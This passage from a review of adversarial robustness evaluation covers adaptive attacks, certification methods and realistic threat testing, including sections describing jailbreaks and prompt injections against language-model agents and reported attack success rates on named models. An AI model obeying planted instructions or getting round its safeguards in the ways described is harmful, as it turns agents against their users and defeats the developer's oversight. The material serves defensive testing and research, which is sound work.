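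The detectors kept some real robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides. Blending images added almost nothing to the 42.5% that the underlying model scored without it.

Some of the original tests ended too soon. For the group of models, the designers had run their gradient attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack fooled the models on the remaining images. A well-designed fixed suite of attacks would probably have revealed most of this drop in accuracy.

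The mistake in testing the detectors was harder to see. The defence chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could also raise the correct class's score by the same amount, leaving the label unchanged. The new attack instead raised the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand attack because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

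"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" covers thirteen defences chosen to illustrate different ideas, so its results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. However, it reports on every defence selected, and the designers of twelve of them acknowledged that the attacks worked.

AutoAttack would not have been enough to replace the tailored attacks. It had covered four of the thirteen defences, and in two of those cases it succeeded only partly where the tailored attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They conclude that a standard attack is a useful sanity check, but the evidence for a defence should come from attacks designed for it.

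Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the few that withstand them, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and that robustness under one threat model doesn't carry over to another.

### Warning signs of a weak attack

Developers can often spot a failed test from its results. Carlini and colleagues list several patterns that should not occur if the attacks are working, most of which Athalye and colleagues had also described.

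| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks | An attacker with the parameters can do everything an outsider can |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Extra steps should make the attack stronger |
| Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks fail | A working gradient search should do better than chance |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | It allows every change that the smaller budget allowed |
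| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |

Thermometer encoding showed the first of these signs. A model using it correctly classified 80% of images under the designers' white-box attack, but only 67% of adversarial examples prepared on another model.

Researchers can also misread signs of gradient masking. The designers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, and took the fall in accuracy as evidence against masking. But that budget lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues recognised the figure as a sign of masking, which they traced to unstable arithmetic in the code.

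A test with none of these signs may still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the results for a detector that was reported to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples, partly because its designers had published few other figures. They then wrote an attack that the detector never caught. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some researchers have nevertheless used five such signs as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs don't identify every case of masking.

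### Testing the attack with planted failures

A more direct way to check an attack is to plant adversarial examples in a model and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by analogy with mathematics. Readers can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without disproving the theorem. Similarly, they should be able to reject a robustness figure by showing that the attack behind it was too weak, without breaking the defence.

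The check keeps all of the model except its final layer. Write f*(x) for the values that the model computes from an image x just before that layer. For each test image, the tester picks random points well inside the perturbation budget and one or more points on its edge. They then train a new final layer, g, to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. The modified classifier is

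h(x) = g(f*(x))

If g separates the two groups perfectly, each edge point is an adversarial example for h, because it lies within the budget but gets a different label from the original image. If g can't separate them, the tester skips that image. For the remaining images, the tester runs the original attack on h and records how often it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random changes, because the attack's success is weak evidence if random changes would also have found an adversarial example.

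The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the check. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defences, but the failures included the evaluations of both unbroken ones. In one of these two, the attack found the planted adversarial examples for only 4% of images because a programming error changed the model's behaviour during the attack. Correcting the error and running the attack for more steps reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence included a detector that the original attack had ignored, and attacking both the model and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

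Two flawed evaluations passed the check. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the model's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. Failing the check isn't conclusive about the defence either, because four of the improved attacks also failed it despite being strong enough to do serious damage.

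For the invented classifier, suppose the suite finds planted examples for 62% of the images and the adapted attack finds them for 97%. The 62% would be reason enough for the developer not to trust the robust accuracy of 55.0%, even before anyone had written the adapted attack.

### Why language models are harder to test

Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material the model processes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had found rates near zero.

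Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones in image classification, because "harmful" text has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label is easy to recognise. Testers often use another language model to judge the output, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can also score well simply because both miss the same harmful text.

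Attacks on language models also have no obvious perturbation budget. Testers limit changes to an image so that its correct label stays the same. A language model should never produce certain outputs whatever the input, so testers have no similar reason to limit what an attacker may write. The resulting space of inputs is much larger, and it is hard to search because text doesn't vary smoothly as brightness does. Skilled people still find attacks that automated methods miss. Finally, companies update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

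Strong adaptive tests have become difficult to run, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that only adaptive tests count. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower, formally defined problems, much as the field did with small changes to images.

They also consider the opposite view, that the field is finally studying real security problems instead of artificial ones, and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They answer that a model may resist typical attacks better without improving much against the worst ones. They support this with case studies rather than measurements over time, so their argument that progress is hard to measure is stronger than their argument that there hasn't been any.

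### Cost, repeatability and skill

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 re-evaluation, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. They also estimate that researchers publish only one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten that propose them. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers on different defences with public code. They spent a few hours on each but could get the code to run for only 46.

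The result also depends on who does the testing. Two teams wrote adaptive attacks for the class detectors described above, and one measured 55% robust accuracy while the other measured 37%. A fixed suite of attacks avoids this dependence on the tester, even if its figures are too high.

Some of these difficulties matter less inside a company, where testers already have working code. Somebody still has to design the first adapted attack, but the testers can save it and run it again on every retrained version that uses the same defence. They need a new attack when the defence changes, or when a check with planted failures shows that the old one no longer works well.

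### Can AI agents do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate defences comprehensively. AI agents that can read and write code have since made this less certain. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether these agents can break published image defences on their own, and counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its ordinary accuracy.

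The best agent on real research code broke 11 of 51 defences, or about 21%. A different agent did best on 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, breaking 18 (75%). The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The agent that did best on the real code failed to obtain usable gradients for 29 of the 51 defences, so it never properly attacked them. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

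An agent's successful attacks are easy to verify, but when it fails, it may have missed a weakness, as a human tester might. A developer could still run an agent on each new version, treat every confirmed success as a real weakness, and plant known weaknesses to judge how strongly the agent's failed attacks suggest that the defence works.

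## Mathematical guarantees in place of attacks

When an attack on a model fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Certification tries to remove this doubt by proving that the model gives the same answer for every change within the perturbation budget, including changes that no existing attack would find. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents certification as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between people who publish defences and people who break them.

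### A lower bound on robustness

Let C be certified accuracy, the share of test inputs proved correct for every change within the budget. As in the previous section, R* is the true robust accuracy and R(A) is the accuracy left after a set of attacks A. Every input with a proof is robust, and every robust input survives every attack, so

C ≤ R* ≤ R(A)

The invented image classifier still labelled 410 of 1,000 test images correctly after the adapted attack. Suppose a tester can prove robustness for 330 of those. True robust accuracy on this test set then lies between 33.0% and 41.0%, with the other 80 images undecided. The model would pass a release gate set at 30% regardless of future attacks, and it would fail one set at 45%. If the gate were 35%, the team would need more attacks, which can only lower the upper figure, or more proofs, which can only raise the lower one. The range is valid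 only if both figures come from the same model, images and perturbation budget.

A model with low certified accuracy may still be robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack at 8/255, and it kept 41.99% accuracy. They then tried to prove its robustness on the first ten test images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and failed on all ten. The network may well be about as robust as the attack suggests, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a simple linear classifier whose exact safe distance is easy to calculate but may be tiny.

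A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable under small changes to the input, but that answer may still be wrong. On a test set, the labels show which stable answers are correct. Inputs have no labels once the model is in use, so a certificate on a misread road sign would only guarantee that small changes don't correct the mistake.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a guarantee. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original (base) classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each brightness value, where brightness is measured from 0 to 1.

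The guarantee depends on p, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often it wins. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which is a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

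R = σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound on p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling less than 1.2816 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.2816. With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.90, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.2816 = 0.32. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and gives no certificate.

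The formula works because changing the image by δ merely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap a great deal when δ is small compared with the noise. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. Even then, the winning answer keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.2 leaves the winner with at least 68% of the votes, and at 0.32 the guaranteed share reaches 50%. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from the vote shares alone.

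On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% for the model used at 0.5 and 44% for the one used at 3.0.

The certificate is statistical. Each image has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving too large a radius, so a test on 1,000 images could produce about one false certificate on average. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at a noise level (σ) of 0.25, even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

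The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it but serves the faster base classifier has no guarantee. The smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction, and the classifier returned no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can raise that rate, even within the certified radius, by finding changes that bring the vote close to a tie. Those changes wouldn't produce a wrong label, but they could disrupt a service that needs an answer.

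### Networks with limited sensitivity

A developer can avoid sampling by building a network whose scores cannot change quickly. If no change to the input of length d can move the network's scores by more than L × d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. For L2 distance, the certified radius is

(winning score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. The calculation is deterministic and takes a single pass through the network, so the company could attach a certificate to every answer it serves.

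Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants too, but the easy way to bound one is to multiply the bounds of all the layers, which usually gives an L too large for a useful radius. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that each have a constant of 1. This restricts what the network can learn, and until recently most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, and it was still improving with size. Hu et al. had to leave out attention, the component that lets transformers relate distant parts of an input, because its sensitivity is hard to bound. The method therefore can't certify the large transformers that companies already use.

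### Bound propagation and splitting

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness for an existing network without adding noise or redesigning it. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. For each image, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin over all permitted changes. If that bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the predicted label.

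Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It replaces each brightness value with the range that the budget allows, then works out the resulting range at every layer. These ranges are safe but often far too wide. Suppose a single value x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2

where ReLU, a common building block, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the lowest values gives m ≥ −0.3, which proves nothing. But those lowest values can't occur together, because −0.5x is lowest when x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1.

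Linear bound propagation tracks such connections by using straight lines instead of fixed ranges. ReLU(x) is never below the line 0.5x, so m ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.2, and the proof succeeds. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, searches for the lines that give the best bound.

In a real network, the lines may still be too loose. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller regions, bounds each one separately, and splits again wherever the result is inconclusive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. With unlimited time, the method would settle nearly every case, but the number of regions can grow exponentially. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm is fast on all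 of them.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verification researchers hold an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool solves a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the tool α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182.

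| Cases | Parameters | Time per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Hard cases from networks trained for certification | Not listed | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
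| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The 94% counts refuted properties as solved, so it is not a certified accuracy. On 45 cases involving traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and proved none of the properties. Nearly a third of all cases come from the tiny sentence classifiers. The VGG-16 results show that a verifier can handle a large network, but some of the 18 cases allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers were harder to verify, even at a budget of 1/255, although they are much smaller than VGG-16.

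Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN gave only one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than the winner. But it gave ten faulty answers elsewhere, and these 200 cases are poor at exposing false proofs because their designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples. It would be useful to check ACT's result with a second tool before relying on it. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases with no faulty answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so writing a competitive verifier no longer takes years.

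Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations and may behave differently very close to a decision boundary. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

Networks do best in verification when their developers train them for it. In certified training, the developer lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually calculated with intervals. Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. The best recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues trained a student network to imitate, on attacked images, an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture, while also penalising wide interval bounds.

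| CIFAR-10 model | Budget | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | Not listed | 40.39% |
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Not listed |

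(The zeros are estimates, based on the first ten images for each teacher.)

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one point, so further attacks would be almost pointless. However, its clean accuracy is nearly 20 points lower than the teacher's. The teacher also scores about five points higher under attack, and a new attack would have to lower that score by more than six points before the student was certain to be more robust. Most developers would probably still choose the teacher, unless they needed to guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

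SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 among the methods that Melis and colleagues compared, but this is still about 35 points below the best accuracy measured under attack. Some of the gap comes from model size and training data rather than certification, because the leaderboard models are much larger and the student had only seven layers. But developers can't simply certify the larger models, so they still face the gap when choosing what to release.

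Computing limits can also make certified scores hard to compare. At 2/255, one network in the set that supplied the competition's hard cases had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, while a wider version had 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of images for the first and 14.33% for the second, even with 1,000 seconds per image. If all of those images were robust, the true figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network might be more robust despite its lower certified score.

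### How much the guarantee is worth

The most common objection is that the certified radii are too small to matter. An L2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, lets each value change by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover everything in the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255, but the 2019 smoothed classifiers had only 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0.

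Like an attack score, a certificate holds only for a specified distance, and some security engineers doubt that small changes are the right threat. Researchers can sometimes describe a more realistic change mathematically, such as the effect of moving a camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 cases in one competition set of this kind, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

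Computing time is a further obstacle for models that change often, because the developer has to repeat the proofs after every retraining. In 2019 tests by Cohen and colleagues, smoothing took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take about 42 hours. Newer hardware is faster, and a team could certify a sample, but a nightly release would still need a faster test. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem because each certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

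Certification makes the most sense for small models with few inputs and a clear definition of failure. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs and 300 neurons each, and three tools proved or refuted all 186 properties. Some of the original checks had taken days or never finished. Each of the 47 refuted properties comes with a specific input that violates it, which the developer can examine.

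### Larger models and text

For language models, exact proofs cover only small parts of the system. The sentence classifiers in the competition take as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier was correct throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases. Nobody verified the separate language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

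*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. On the first layer, at a budget of 0.005, interval bounds certified 8.5% of the queries and CROWN's linear bounds certified 0.2%. A method designed for attention certified 47.9% of queries on the next layer, at a smaller budget of 0.001. Each of these results covers one layer, but a guarantee about the model's answers would have to cover every layer. Work on other designs for long texts is also at an early stage. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested only two-layer models, none of them pretrained.

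Smoothing scales better because it treats the model as a black box, but there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the user's request and leaves the developer's instructions intact. To see how deletion can give a guarantee, suppose a system repeatedly keeps 10 random words from a 100-word request and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker has replaced three words, 73% of the samples contain none of them, so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the votes. A refusal that wins more than 77% of the votes on the original request therefore keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces 20 words, only about 10% of the samples are unaffected, and the guarantee disappears. Another drawback is that the model has to judge each request from a tenth of its words.

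Other papers extend smoothing to more kinds of language model. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts it to models that send each piece of text to different sub-networks, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses defences that work even on closed models. But a guarantee that covers only a limited number of changed words is of little use when an attacker can write the whole request. A proof also needs a formal definition of harmful text, and none exists. As a result, no current method can certify that a large general-purpose language model will resist every jailbreak.

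## Testing the deployed system against realistic attackers

In most of the image tests described so far, the attacker is given a picture and may change it only slightly. Some researchers doubt that real attackers would keep to this limit. They want developers to start from the attacker's goal and to test the model together with the filters, tools and human checks it will be deployed with.

### The case against small changes

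In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, since the attack may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input.

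They sorted attackers by the inputs that would serve their purpose:

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a camera and a guard |
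| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

For several of these attackers, a perturbation budget has no obvious meaning. A spammer can create an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The people watching the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping.

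Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used the standard rules, under which the attacker is given a random test image and may change it by at most ε. They knew of no applied work that identified who might attack a real system and then used those rules to secure it.

The most common example in the papers was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind and no detector is perfect. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a detector that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often. Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary models showed that developers face this trade-off.

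The same reasoning applies to the glasses that Sharif and others designed to fool face recognition. At a guarded entrance, an attacker would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and others made a related argument from industry experience in a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which presented three case studies and reviewed recent papers from the main security conferences. One case study covered fake login pages that had caused problems for a commercial phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping the logos they copied. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the main finding was that Apruzzese and others could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to build a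 real-world attack.

Gradients may be of little use to an outsider attacking an intrusion detector, which looks for signs of a break-in in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker can't see the detector's gradients and usually can't query it either. The detector's input measurements also depend on one another, so the attacker can't change one freely. The practical attack is therefore a simple change made without feedback from the detector. If this is right, defences against gradient attacks require a lot of resources for little benefit in this field.

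The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. Companies can only study the attacks they notice, and successful intruders have no reason to publish their methods. Attackers also choose methods partly by cost, and sophisticated attacks seem to be getting cheaper, since AI agents have broken published image defences for a few dollars each.

An attacker may also find the same damaging inputs without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using a gradient to calculate which changes look promising. Because the gradient mainly saves effort, a gradient test can represent a patient attacker with simple tools, if that attacker can query the system or a copy of it.

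That study examined how Gmail checks attachments for malware. A small model identifies each file's type and passes the file to a suitable detector. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled this model in 90% of cases, which let the researchers send malware through Gmail. After they strengthened the model, even an attacker with large resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the stronger version. Testing one component with small changes to its input exposed a weakness in the whole system, which is evidence against the view that such tests have no practical use.

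### What small-change tests still reveal

Defenders of the standard tests also argue that the tests matter even if nobody attacks the system. Someone who can recognise a frog still recognises it when the brightness of each pixel changes by 8 levels out of 255. If that change alters a classifier's output, the classifier must be relying on something other than what people see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and others supported this idea with an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered training photographs so that an existing model mistook them for other classes, then relabelled each one to match the mistake. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new model trained only on these photographs still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The altered pixels must therefore have contained patterns that help predict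 the class but that people don't notice. A developer has little idea when such patterns will stop working, so a low score is a useful warning even if nobody ever attacks the model.

How useful the score is for judging security depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can send any digital file can make every change that the small-change test allows, as well as many others. A poor score then shows a real weakness, but a good one leaves most of the attacker's options untested. An attacker who can only put objects in front of a camera doesn't control individual pixels, so a developer can't learn much about that threat from either result.

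Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good scientific reasons to study small changes, but they object to papers that present the results as security.

### Four kinds of realistic attack

A test that starts from the attacker's purpose has to cover several kinds of attack that the standard image suite leaves out.

| Attack | Aim | Access | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or object | Make a camera system misread or miss something | Can place things in view | It has to work at different distances and angles, and in different light |
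| Altered malware or spam | Get past a filter | Can send files or messages | The program must still run, or the message must still reach its reader |
| Jailbreak | Get help that a language model should refuse | An ordinary user's account | The answer has to be useful for the forbidden purpose |
| Prompt injection | Make an AI agent act against its user | Can put text in a web page, email or file that the agent will read | The agent is busy with somebody else's task |

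To test a printed patch, a tester photographs it under many conditions and reports how often the system fails. Gilmer and colleagues note that the physical stop signs altered by Evtimov and others were far from subtle. A sensible control is to cover the same area with plain paper. If the system fails just as often, the pattern on the patch adds nothing, and the system has an ordinary problem with partly hidden signs.

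A malware file that evades the detector is a successful attack only if it still works. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes in the features a detector measures, because they can rewrite a program in many ways without changing what it does. The researchers still saw a use for imperfect detectors, which can catch careless malware authors, help analysts sort files, or rely on features that are hard to alter.

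Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because both consist of text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. A company can suspend the account of someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but that doesn't help against an attacker who hides instructions on a web page and has no account.

### The model and the safeguards around it

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that adversarial examples are only one way to attack a deployed system. The system also has defences beyond the model. OpenAI describes three layers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model has learned to refuse some requests, separate classifiers look for dangerous activity, and staff and software search for misuse afterwards so that the company can act against it. Testing only the model would leave out the classifiers and the search for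 misuse.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, varied so much by setting that no single robustness score could have described the model. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

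Many companies offer one model through several products, so there may be several systems to test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The website's system prompt includes safety instructions, so testing only the website would have made the model look safer than it was for some businesses that build on it.

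A test of the full system can miss a weak layer if a strong one blocks the same attacks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found an example when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards. With all the production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a set about evading biosecurity screening. When OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

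SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and had updated versions to test by 6 November. A tester who saw only the production system would have found nothing wrong, and OpenAI would have released a model that depended entirely on its classifiers for those requests. It makes sense to test each layer alone and then all together. The model's own resistance also matters if somebody steals its parameters, because they can then run it without the classifiers.

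### Counting attempts

An attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per task. Suppose a tester gives an AI agent ten tasks and tries to hijack each one 20 times. Twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, all on the same two tasks. The success rate is 6% per attempt and 20% per task. A reader who sees only "6%" may not realise that a persistent attacker could hijack a fifth of the tasks.

The per-task rate cannot fall as the tester makes more attempts, and for Opus 4.6 it rose. The number of attempts should therefore reflect how many a real attacker could make. Usage limits and account suspensions make repeated jailbreak attempts harder, but an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page gets another attempt each time an agent reads it.

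Testers also have to decide which attacks succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims against three Anthropic models. A panel of five language models judged every apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted. This guards against a single unreliable judge, but may discard real successes that are hard to judge. In *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, Google recommends that people check cases where an automatic classifier is uncertain. It also advises testers to include requests that seem innocent but touch on sensitive subjects, since a test with only openly hostile requests would be too easy.

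### Effort and breadth

Counting attempts works well for automated attacks but is of little use for attacks that need a new idea. For these, testers can record how many hours a skilled person takes to succeed for the first time. The result depends on who the person is and what they know about the safeguards. It also applies only to the first attacker, because anyone who learns the method afterwards may need just a few minutes.

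Developers sometimes report how much effort they put into finding attacks instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of GPU time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that defeat the safeguards across a whole category of forbidden requests. The search may still have missed some. OpenAI reproduces the universal jailbreaks that people report, changes the safeguards, and tests again.

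A universal jailbreak gives an attacker far more than a trick that produces one bad answer. People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A test plan that defines a serious bypass in advance would leave less room for such disputes.

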